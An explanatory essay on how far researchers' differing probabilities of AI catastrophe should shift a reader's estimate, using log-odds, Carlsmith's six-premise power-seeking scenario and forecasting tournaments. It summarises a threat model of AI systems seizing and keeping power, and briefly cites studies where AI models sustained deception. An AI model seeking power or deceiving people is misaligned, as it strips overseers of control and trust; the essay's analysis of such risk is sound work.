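# How much researchers' differing probabilities for the same AI outcome should move a reader's own estimate

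## What a stated probability is, and twelve reviewers' numbers for one scenario

Researchers who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often state their views as probabilities, such as the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction by 2100 or that AI systems take power from people and keep it. Their published estimates for a single outcome can differ by a factor of a thousand or more, even among people who have read the same arguments. There is no record of past cases to show who is right, and it will take decades to find out whether most of these outcomes happen.

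A reader who sees such a set of numbers usually already has at least a rough estimate and has to decide how far to move it. Philosophers call the general problem peer disagreement. Any answer depends on what the numbers mean and where they come from, so this section first defines some terms, then gives a real set of numbers on which to try each later step.

### Credence, odds and log-odds

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* connects credences with betting prices, so someone whose credence in a claim is 0.05 should find $5 an acceptable price for a bet that pays $100 if the claim is true. This connection gives the number a meaning, but it is loose. A person who hates gambling may turn down a bet at any price, and a bet on a catastrophe that ends human civilisation is imaginary because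 the winner could hardly collect. A credence of 5% describes how one person weighs what they know, rather than a measured frequency such as the share of days on which it rains in Delhi.

A person's credences have to be consistent with each other. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation would pay $75 and $30 for two bets that together return $100 whatever happens, a certain loss of $5. Bayesians (philosophers who study how credences ought to behave) disagree about which starting credences are reasonable, and some accept any that are consistent. Two people can therefore assign very different probabilities to the same catastrophe without either having made an arithmetic mistake.

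Odds express the same belief as the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, or p / (1 − p). A credence of 5% gives odds of 0.05 / 0.95 = 1/19, or 1 to 19. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability, so 1/19 divided by 20/19 gives 1/20, or 5%. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Every log-odds figure below uses base 10, so a difference of one unit is a factor of ten in the odds. Credences of 5%, 50% and 95% have log-odds of −1.28, 0 and +1.28.

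Odds are useful because Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a credence on new evidence, is simple when written in them. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. With log-odds, the multiplication becomes addition. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a page from an online encyclopedia of mathematics, gives an example in which one blood donor in 100,000 has HIV and a positive screening test is 500 times more probable for an infected donor than for a healthy one. After a positive result, the odds of infection are 500 to 100,000, or 1 to 200, a probability of about 0.5%. In log-odds, −5 plus 2.7 gives −2.3.

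This is why 0.1% and 1% are further apart than 50% and 60%, although the gap in percentage points is less than a tenth as wide. Moving from 50% to 60% changes the odds from 1:1 to 3:2, which takes a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Moving from 0.1% to 1% changes them from 1:999 to 1:99, which takes a likelihood ratio of about 10. Evidence that strong would move someone from 50% to 91%. Two researchers at 0.1% and 1% may both seem to think the outcome unlikely, but one would need strong evidence to reach the other's estimate.

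Percentages are still the better scale for some purposes, such as deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe. The expected loss is proportional to the probability, so a difference of ten percentage points matters more than a difference of one. Log-odds are the scale for measuring how much evidence separates two people. They also show why a credence of exactly zero is odd, because its log-odds are minus infinity and no finite amount of evidence could raise it.

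### Independent impressions and all-things-considered credences

A person's stated probability may or may not already allow for what others think. *Independent impressions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes the two cases. An independent impression is what a person would believe without counting the mere fact that others hold their opinions, though it may draw on any of their reasons the person knows. An all-things-considered credence also takes into account those opinions and how trustworthy the people who hold them seem. For example, the post's author has the independent impression that an unrecoverable dystopia may well be more likely than human extinction. Few people who have thought hard about such risks seem to agree, so the author's all-things-considered view is closer to theirs, and the author uses that view to make decisions.

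Mixing probabilities that people reached alone with ones they adjusted after hearing others leads to double counting. Suppose Anna, thinking alone, arrives at 1%. She then hears that Ben holds 20%, moves about half way towards him on the log-odds scale, and publishes 5%. A reader who weighs Anna's 5% against Ben's 20% has counted Ben's opinion one and a half times and never sees the 1%. If enough people do what Anna did, a group can end up in close agreement and very confident on the basis of a few original judgements, which economists call an information cascade.

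In practice, the separation is hard to maintain. One commenter on the post warns that peers' views will almost certainly influence a person's independent beliefs over time. Published probabilities are also rarely labeled as independent or not. Readers can keep the two apart better in their own estimates by writing down an independent impression before looking at anyone else's number.

### Carlsmith's scenario

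The worked example comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The report examines one way AI could lead to disaster, in which people build very capable AI systems that pursue objectives of their own, the objectives turn out to be faulty, and the systems gain power over people because power is useful for almost any objective. Carlsmith broke this scenario into six premises, all with a deadline of 2070. The reviewers' answers refer to the premises by their short names.

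1. Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (scientific research, military or business strategy, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that have a reasonably accurate grasp of what gaining power over humans would achieve.
2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build such systems so that they would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
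4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Disempowerment: the power-seeking grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: this loss of power amounts to an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had.

Each premise's probability assumes that all the earlier premises hold, so the product of the six is the probability that the whole scenario comes true. Carlsmith's own six probabilities range from 40% to 95% and multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to above 10%. His odds had therefore at least doubled in about a year, from about 1:19 to more than 1:9.

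Carlsmith asked readers to hold his numbers, including the 5%, "very lightly" and did not think he had worded the premises precisely enough for a prediction market. When he used low and high probabilities for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He thought 5% was slightly too low as an estimate of catastrophe from power-seeking AI, because such a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and he would have added a percentage point or two.

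The 5% is not a purely independent impression either. Carlsmith had general doubts about his own argument because detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong and because most of the people he discussed the subject with already worried about it. He tried to allow for both in his numbers, but says he did so only hazily.

### The twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked people to review the report and give their own probabilities. Twelve of them, including academic philosophers, AI safety researchers and a forecaster, let Carlsmith publish their answers, two anonymously. The table lists their overall probabilities for the scenario by 2070, from lowest to highest. Some are the product of the reviewer's probabilities for each premise, and others are direct estimates for the whole scenario.

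| Reviewer | Overall probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | about 1 to 5 million | −6.70 |
| Anonymous 2 (academic computer scientist) | below 0.001% | longer than 1 to 100,000 | below −5.00 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | 1 to 249 | −2.40 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 1 to 199 | −2.30 |
| David Wallace | 2% | 1 to 49 | −1.69 |
| Anonymous 1 (software engineer on an AI research team) | 2% | 1 to 49 | −1.69 |
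| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | about 1 to 28 | −1.44 |
| Neel Nanda | 9% | about 1 to 10 | −1.00 |
| Ben Levinstein | 12% | about 1 to 7 | −0.87 |
| Eli Lifland | 30% | about 1 to 2.3 | −0.37 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 65% | about 1.9 to 1 | +0.27 |
| Nate Soares | above 77% | better than 3.3 to 1 | above +0.52 |

These numbers date from 2021 to 2023. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and several of the reviewers may have changed their minds, so the table is only a worked example and shouldn't be quoted as their current views.

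Soares's odds are over 16 million times Thorstad's, a difference of more than seven units of log-odds. Much of that gap comes from the two lowest estimates, but the other ten still range from 0.4% to above 77%, a factor of more than 800 in the odds.

Carlsmith's account of his own wavering gives a rough idea of how much of this spread to take seriously. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, and four of the reviewers (Wallace, Anonymous 1, Tarsney and Nanda) fall within that range. If the reviewers' numbers are about as unsteady as his, a reader should make little of the difference between 2% and 9% in this table. His low and high inputs gave a wider range, from 1% to 40%, which also includes Levinstein and Lifland. Of the other six reviewers, four are below 1% and two are above 40%.

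Good Judgment, a forecasting company, separately asked 21 superforecasters to review the report. Superforecasters are people picked for high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-term questions. Their combined estimate in May 2023 was 1%. Carlsmith wrote in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that he had moved somewhat, but not heavily, towards their view.

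### Two larger studies

The twelve reviewers are a small, non-random sample. Several later steps also use two larger projects run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge forecasts.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to a post Williams wrote with the institute. Its 172 questions were about threats to humanity, and some would resolve within a couple of years while others extended to 2100. Participants forecast alone and then in teams, wrote down their reasons, and could earn money for persuading others. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to pay the forecaster, so on the long-range questions the institute rewarded people for predicting the other participants' answers.

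The median (the middle answer) for the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was about 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters, or odds of roughly 1 to 32 and 1 to 262, a factor of eight apart. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians for extinction from any cause of 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. In percentage points, the two groups differed more over AI than over any other risk. Neither group materially moved the other in months of discussion, despite the payments for good arguments, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. By 2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the two groups were about equally accurate on them, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

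The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 and plans to survey it every month for three years. At launch, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. The institute can repeat an old question to see whether the panel's views have shifted. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first time it did this, in 2026.

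The panel also gave forecasts that depend on the speed of AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines the outcome as a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert put its probability by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Many people could survive such a catastrophe and still be in charge of their future, so neither figure is directly comparable to the twelve reviewers' answers.

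### The steps

A reader with a set of numbers like these, and an estimate of their own, can take the following steps in order:

1. Decide whether another person's probability is evidence at all.
2. Check that the numbers answer the same question.
3. Look at who is on the list and how far their opinions overlap.
4. Weigh the forecasters' past records.
5. Find the premises on which they differ.
6. Combine the numbers into one.
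7. Work out what the spread means.
8. Revise one's own estimate.

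## Whether another person's probability is evidence

How a researcher arrived at a 60% chance of an AI catastrophe determines whether the figure is evidence about AI or only about the researcher. Under Bayes' rule, a stated probability is an observation like any other, such as a positive blood test. It should raise the reader's credence in a catastrophe only if the researcher would be more likely to state it when a catastrophe is going to happen than when it isn't. Goldman (2001) applied the same test to experts' beliefs in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, a paper on how laypeople can choose between experts who disagree.

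Because a future catastrophe can't affect what researchers say today, their probabilities are evidence about it only if those probabilities depend on present facts that make it more or less likely. For example, if AI systems are very hard to control, a catastrophe is more likely, and researchers are also more likely to see experiments fail in ways that worry them. A researcher who would hold the same opinion however those experiments turned out gives the reader no information about the experiments.

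### The likelihood ratio of a statement

Suppose a reader thinks an AI catastrophe has a 5% probability, and a researcher states a probability of 50% or more. The reader thinks the researcher would have a 40% chance of giving an answer that high if the catastrophe were going to happen, and a 20% chance if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 0.4 / 0.2 = 2, so the reader's odds go from 1:19 to 2:19, which is a probability of 2/21, or about 9.5%. If the two chances were equal, the ratio would be 1 and the reader would stay at 5%.

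The same judgement determines how far a lower figure should move the reader. The researcher would answer below 50% with chance 0.6 if the catastrophe were coming and 0.8 if it weren't, a ratio of 0.75, which lowers the reader's estimate from 5% to 3.8%. Before hearing the answer, the reader should expect a high one about 21% of the time. Weighted by their chances, the two possible updated estimates, 9.5% and 3.8%, average to the original 5%. A reader who would raise their estimate after a high answer should therefore lower it after a low one.

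How far a reader should move depends on how much more likely the researcher would be to state that probability if the catastrophe were coming than if it weren't, and not directly on how extreme the probability is. Suppose a habitual pessimist would say "50% or more" with chance 0.90 if the catastrophe were coming and 0.88 if it weren't. The ratio of those chances is about 1.02, which moves a reader from 5% to 5.1%. For someone who rarely says "50% or more", with chances of 0.04 and 0.004, the ratio is 10, and the same reader moves from 5% to 34%. The rule also applies to low probabilities. Among the twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report, David Thorstad gave 0.00002% and Ben Garfinkel gave 0.4%, but Thorstad's lower number is stronger evidence against the scenario only if his answer depends more closely on the facts.

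The reader has to estimate the ratio between chances like 0.4 and 0.2 by considering what might have led the researcher to state a particular probability. A laboratory can measure such chances for a blood test by trying it on people who have the disease and people who don't, but there is no collection of past AI catastrophes on which to test a researcher's forecasts.

### What can lie behind a number

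A researcher may have evidence that the reader lacks, such as the results of unpublished safety tests at an AI company. In *Updating on the evidence of others*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024) examine how to revise an opinion after learning someone else's opinion but not the evidence behind it. One rule they discuss, for opinions about objective chances, in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

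Another person's probability can change a reader's estimate a lot. Suppose a reader and a researcher both start at 1%, and separate evidence takes the reader to 5% and the researcher to 10%. The researcher's evidence has multiplied the odds by 11, from 1:99 to 1:9. If that evidence is independent of the reader's, the reader should also multiply their own odds by 11, from 1:19 to 11:19, or about 37%. The result is well above both estimates because each person had only part of the evidence. The calculation is wrong if the evidence overlaps, as it usually does among people who study AI risk.

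A researcher with no extra facts may still reason better from the facts that everyone has. Carlsmith's reviewers had all read the same report, so much of the gap between 0.4% and 65% probably comes from how they assessed it and what they already believed. Thinking more about the issue should help. Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 9% among those who had thought about the issue a lot and 5% among those who had thought about it little. This is only a weak reason to lean towards the higher figure because, as Grace and colleagues note, people who are already worried may think about the subject more.

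Laypeople can sometimes recognise better reasoning without being able to follow all of it. Goldman describes a debate in which one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of evidence the other presents, and the other offers none. A listener who can't assess the rebuttals still has some reason to think the first expert knows more. Goldman warns against relying on quick and smooth answers, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce them too.

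A person's stated probability can also reflect things that have little to do with AI, such as a gloomy temperament, a career that depends on one answer, or the audience. In a discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant described two conversations with people who seemed likely to be put off by high probabilities that AI would soon transform the world. Afterward, the participant noticed that they had unintentionally given unusually low figures.

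Funding can weaken a source in the same way. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the papers funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. Suppose half of the drugs in each group were poor. Even if every unfavourable conclusion was about a poor drug, only 10% of the poor drugs in the company-funded papers received one. A company-funded paper without an unfavourable conclusion then has a likelihood ratio of at most 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, in favour of the drug being good. The limit for a nonprofit-funded paper is 1 / 0.24, or about 4.2. The companies may also have chosen to fund studies of drugs they expected to do well, which would explain part of the gap.

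### Arguments the reader already knows

Researchers often publish their arguments along with their probabilities, and a reader who counts both in full counts much of the same evidence twice. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a patient who takes several tests for one disease. If the second test tends to give a false positive whenever the first does, a patient who treats the tests as independent will change their estimate of having the disease too much.

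Suppose the reader who began at 5% studies the researcher's full argument before hearing any number, finds it fairly good, and moves to 9.5%. The researcher then says "50% or more". If the reader knows that the researcher believes this argument, they already expect a high number, whether or not the catastrophe is coming. The chance of hearing "50% or more" might now be 0.85 if it is coming and 0.75 if it isn't. The ratio of these chances is about 1.13, which moves the reader from 9.5% to 10.7%, whereas doubling the odds again would give 17%.

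The small remaining move reflects that a competent person has examined the argument and still finds it convincing, and might have checked something the reader missed. This matters more when the argument is technical because, as Goldman points out, novices often can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or how strongly they support the conclusion. A reader who has skimmed a summary of Carlsmith's report should give the reviewers' numbers more weight than a reader who has worked through all six premises should.

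The blogger Scott Alexander compares quoting an AI scientist's probability to saying that climatologists believe in global warming (*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Astral Codex Ten). Neither is an argument, but a listener can learn from either that knowledgeable people have arguments and were convinced by them. Someone who then reads the arguments needs the number less.

A survey at a public event fits this account. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, questioned people at Harvard before and after a talk and discussion that lasted about an hour. The speaker was Nate Soares, who gave the highest probability of the twelve reviewers. Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the arguments, 60% raised their probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment and none lowered it. Of the 32 who had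 heard a great deal, 75% gave the same answer as before. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their probability and two lowered it.

This would make sense if the experienced listeners had already taken the arguments into account. It could also mean newcomers are easier to sway or felt more pressure to agree with the speaker. Respondents chose from seven ranges, some of them 20 percentage points wide, so the survey missed smaller changes.

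### Narayanan and Kapoor's critique

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on anyone's probability of human extinction from AI. They largely agree with Alexander that probabilities for one-off events make sense in principle, but argue that nothing reliable supports these particular estimates. They consider three things that might support a forecast: similar past cases, a theory, and the forecaster's record.

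An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the estimate might differ by 20% depending on which past data the insurer uses. Political events are harder to predict, but a forecaster who wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro could at least look at other failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

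Theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does for asteroids. Nobody has recorded an impact large enough to end civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from how frequency falls with size. They can also use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is to estimate how much computing power human-level AI needs by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions in these estimates much shakier than those for asteroids, and the estimates don't cover loss of control.

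The remaining evidence is the forecaster's record, which would have to come from other subjects. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over. They also point out how hard it is to test forecasters on rare events. If one forecaster reports the true probability of every event and another does the same but never goes below 1%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the first come out ahead under the logarithmic score, a common rule for grading probabilities. A good record is therefore almost no evidence of whether someone's 1% should have been one in a million. Since then, the Forecasting Research Institute has found no correlation in its tournament between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

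The statistical problem makes a forecaster's record nearly useless for choosing between the lowest numbers in Carlsmith's table. A record is more useful for judging the highest numbers, because a few dozen forecasts are enough to expose someone who says 50% for things that happen 5% of the time. The doubt about whether forecasting skill carries over to AI applies in both cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor also read the reasons participants gave in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They found speculation about how AI might take over or why it might leave people alone, but no quantitative models of the danger. They think the forecasters had no special knowledge that would make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. If they are right, the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

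They also suspect that the numbers are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and within the AI safety community, giving a high probability of doom can be a way to show commitment. They acknowledge reasons why forecasters might go too low, but set those aside because the burden of proof falls on people who want governments to restrict AI. That rule is reasonable in a debate about legislation, but it doesn't apply to a reader trying to form an accurate estimate, who should look for errors in both directions.

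### Researchers with no settled opinion

Another objection is that many survey respondents have no probability in mind until someone asks for one. They may think human extinction is too speculative to have a view on, and type "5" because the form requires a number and 5% seems small but not dismissive. If they would type "5" whatever the facts were, the answer has a likelihood ratio of 1.

The survey by Grace and colleagues gives this objection some support. They asked one group how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. They asked a second group how likely it was that human inability to control future advanced AI systems would cause the same outcome. The second scenario is a special case of the first, so its probability can't be higher. Yet the median answer was 5% to the first question and 10% to the second.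 The previous year's survey had the same two medians, so the difference is unlikely to be a fluke. A more detailed scenario can seem more probable because it is easier to picture.

People with less training may have even less of a fixed view. Grace and colleagues mention a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are probably less affected by how a question is asked, since they are used to numbers, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many experts with strong machine learning skills have had limited exposure to the main ideas in AI safety.

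A large survey can average out random errors, but not an error that pushes most respondents in the same direction. If a change of wording doubles the median, asking another thousand people will only measure the effect of the wording more precisely. The objection is therefore quite damaging to surveys in which each person spends a few seconds on the question. It applies less to Carlsmith's reviewers, who had read a long report first. But Carlsmith's own estimate varied with his mood, even though he had thought about the subject for much longer than most survey respondents.

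### Why the numbers can still count

One reply is that people who refuse to state a probability still act as if they had one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, when engineers who warned of danger had no large statistical trials to draw on either. It argues that decision-makers must rely on experts' rough judgements when they can't avoid a choice and doing nothing is one of the options. For example, suppose a measure costing $1 billion would certainly prevent an AI disaster costing $1 trillion. A government that compares expected costs and rejects the measure is acting as if the probability of the disaster were below 0.1%, whether or not any official has stated a probability.

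Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have governments choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. This works where such policies exist, but governments still have to decide whether to restrict AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions, which they think are likely to increase the risk. A commenter on their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it.

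The reply shows that a decision-maker needs some probability, but not that other people's numbers are a good source for it, since the decision-maker could rely on their own. Other people's numbers are a good source only if they carry at least a little information.

Suppose a reader finds Narayanan and Kapoor mostly convincing and thinks there is a 75% chance that a researcher's number has no connection with the facts. If it has none, the researcher would say "50% or more" with chance 0.3 whether or not the catastrophe were coming. In the other 25% of cases, the researcher has some insight and would say it with chance 0.4 if the catastrophe were coming and 0.1 if it weren't. The weighted averages are 0.325 and 0.25, a ratio of 1.3, which moves the reader from 5% to 6.4%. To justify staying at exactly 5%, the reader would have to be certain that the researcher has no insight, and nothing in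 the critique supports that much certainty. Grace and colleagues defend their survey in a similar way. They concede that AI researchers' forecasts are unreliable, but think that familiarity with the technology makes the researchers' guesses better informed than most.

Researchers also have slightly more evidence to draw on than they did in 2024. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, mentions a study in which AI models kept up a deception 85% of the time, and another in which they recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Lohn thinks such studies have begun to replace ignorance with evidence, although most of the work remains.

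Narayanan and Kapoor show that nobody's probability of extinction from AI deserves the trust people give to an insurance table or an asteroid estimate. They also argue convincingly that a government needs a better justification than a forecaster's hunch to limit people's freedom. But unreliable numbers are no reason to think the risk is low. If a researcher's estimate has a likelihood ratio near 1, a reader who started at 30% should stay near 30%. Their opponents are right that weak evidence deserves some weight, but this supports moving from 5% to 6% or 7% on one researcher's word much better than it supports moving to 30%.

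### Signs that a number is thin

A probability given without reasons is the clearest warning sign. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain the method and evidence behind each forecast, not to stop publishing them. Readers can then check whether the number is supported and whether it adds to what they already know. Alexander, who disagrees with them about much else, accepts that a probability doesn't show how much thought went into it. A philosopher who has studied religion for a lifetime and a teenager who has considered it for two seconds can both say they aren't sure whether God exists. Alexander advises asking people how much thought they have given the question.

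A missing time frame is another bad sign. Carlsmith's scenario has a deadline, but "a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity" could refer to the next decade or to the rest of history. A person who hasn't chosen between them probably hasn't thought much about how it would happen.

Round figures given in interviews deserve particular caution. Someone who says "10%" may mean only that the danger is real but unlikely, and might give the same figure for a wide range of beliefs. Listeners also interpret such figures differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider about a thousand times too high for that label. Roundness alone proves little, since Carlsmith's 5% is also round, but it matters when the speaker can't explain why the figure isn't half or twice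 as large.

A researcher's probability may also be borrowed from earlier forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect forecasters to start from the published medians of earlier tournaments and adjust them slightly. If they are right, a new estimate of 3% may be little more than a repeat of an earlier one. When a reader can question the researcher, Lohn suggests asking separately how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and against it. If the researcher can say little in answer to either question, the reader has almost no reason to change their own estimate.

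## Checking that the numbers answer the same question

Two researchers whose probabilities differ by a factor of ten may not disagree at all, because one may mean human extinction by 2070 and the other any serious disaster at any time. Before treating a gap between two numbers as a disagreement, a reader should write down four things about each number:

1. Outcome: what exactly would have to happen.
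2. Deadline: by when.
3. Condition: what the forecaster took for granted, for example that highly capable AI will exist.
4. Kind of credence: an independent impression or an all-things-considered credence.

The date of the forecast and the form of the answer (a percentage, odds, or a choice between ranges) are also worth noting.

Lists of "p(doom)" figures, people's probabilities of an AI disaster, rarely give all of this. The campaign group PauseAI warns on its own list that the time horizon is often missing. Five of the figures in the table come from *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of statements by well-known researchers on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Nate Soares co-wrote. The sixth is from Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, and was reported in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*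 (2026).

| Who | Probability | Outcome | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano (2023) | 20% | most humans die | 10 years after powerful AI | probably that powerful AI exists |
| Paul Christiano (2023) | 46% | humanity irreversibly messes up its future | 10 years after powerful AI | probably that powerful AI exists |
| Victoria Krakovna (2023) | about 20% | Krakovna personally dies from AI | 2100 | none |
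| Yoshua Bengio (2023) | about 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | none given | none given |
| Emad Mostaque (2024) | 50% | AI wipes out humanity | explicitly none | AI development continues as it is |
| Evan Hubinger (2026) | over 10% | human extinction | within ten years | none given |

Christiano, Krakovna and Bengio all gave about 20%, but each meant something different by it. None of the six figures comes with a note on whether it already takes other people's opinions into account.

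### Outcomes

Extinction is a much narrower outcome than permanent loss of human control or "doom", though people often list the three together. Humanity could lose control of its future without dying out, and "doom" may cover either case. Christiano's odds for an irreversibly messed-up future are 3.4 times his odds for most humans dying.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar difference in its 2022 tournament. Participants forecast both human extinction and a catastrophe, from any cause, that kills at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave a 20% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The odds of catastrophe were therefore about four times the odds of extinction for the experts, and about ten times for the superforecasters. A reader who compared the superforecasters'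 9% for catastrophe with the experts' 6% for extinction would wrongly conclude that the superforecasters were more worried.

These factors differ from person to person. Someone who expects any AI that takes over to kill everyone will give nearly the same probability for extinction as for loss of control, while someone who expects it to leave people alive will give very different probabilities for the two.

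### Deadlines and conditions

Changing the deadline can change the probability far more. The superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI was 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100, a 3,800-fold increase from the earliest date to the latest. The AI experts' median rose 150-fold, from 0.02% by 2030 to 3% by 2100. In a later study by the institute, two groups disagreed widely about the risk by 2100 but much less about the risk over 1,000 years.

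Mismatched deadlines can also hide a disagreement. Hubinger's "over 10%" covers only ten years, while the AI experts' 3% covers the rest of the century. Extinction by 2036 is also extinction by 2100, so Hubinger's probability by 2100 must be over 10% too, and Hubinger's odds are at least 3.6 times the experts'. Whenever one outcome includes another, the probability of the narrower one is a minimum for the wider one. The two forecasts were made four years apart, however.

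Estimates that assume different conditions are harder to compare. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave his scenario a 1% probability by 2070. Good Judgment also asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming that AGI exists by 2070, and got 6%. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do most of the mental work people do.

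A reader can convert both numbers to the unconditional probability of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2070. The superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of 40%. Multiplying that by the 6% probability of a catastrophe by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070 gives a 2.4% probability that both happen.

The superforecasters' answers don't show how much of that 2.4% falls before 2070. Suppose AGI arrives in 2050. If the risk is spread evenly over the 150 years from then until 2200, the 20 years before 2070 account for 0.3%. If half of the risk comes in those 20 years, while people are still learning to control such systems, the figure is 1.2%. If all of it does, the figure is 2.4%.

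The superforecasters' 1% needs a smaller correction. It leaves out catastrophes in which one of Carlsmith's six premises fails. Carlsmith would have added one or two percentage points to his own 5% to include them. Raising the 1% in the same proportion gives 1.2% to 1.4%. That lies between 0.3% and 2.4%, so the 1% and the 6% could reflect the same opinion.

The conversion assumes that a catastrophe by 2070 requires AGI by 2070. This may be wrong, because the superforecasters gave 80% to Carlsmith's timelines premise but only 40% to AGI by the same date, so they apparently think AI could meet Carlsmith's definition without being AGI. The conversion also multiplies two group figures as if they came from one person, which doesn't generally give the figure the group would have reached for both events together. The biggest weakness is the guess about timing, which changes the answer by a factor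 of more than seven.

Forecasters also make assumptions about how society will respond, usually without stating them. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects to single p(doom) figures for this reason: a high number could mean that people can't prevent a disaster, or that they could but won't. Suppose two researchers both say 50%, but if governments agreed to halt the most advanced AI projects, one would lower the estimate to 45% and the other to 5%. The two researchers would give a government very different advice even though their published numbers match.

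### Two forecasts of AGI

Forecasts of AGI show how much a definition can matter. In December 2025, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He was still comfortable with that forecast in September 2026, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. But when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026, the median year for AGI was 2050.

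Legg defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. The panel's much stronger definition requires a commercially available system that can do at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a 90th-percentile professional, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI as capable as a typical office worker would meet Legg's definition but fall well short of the panel's.

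The panel's median year of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the probability of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. The panel's other answers imply about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the probability reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These are dates by which most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it first exists.

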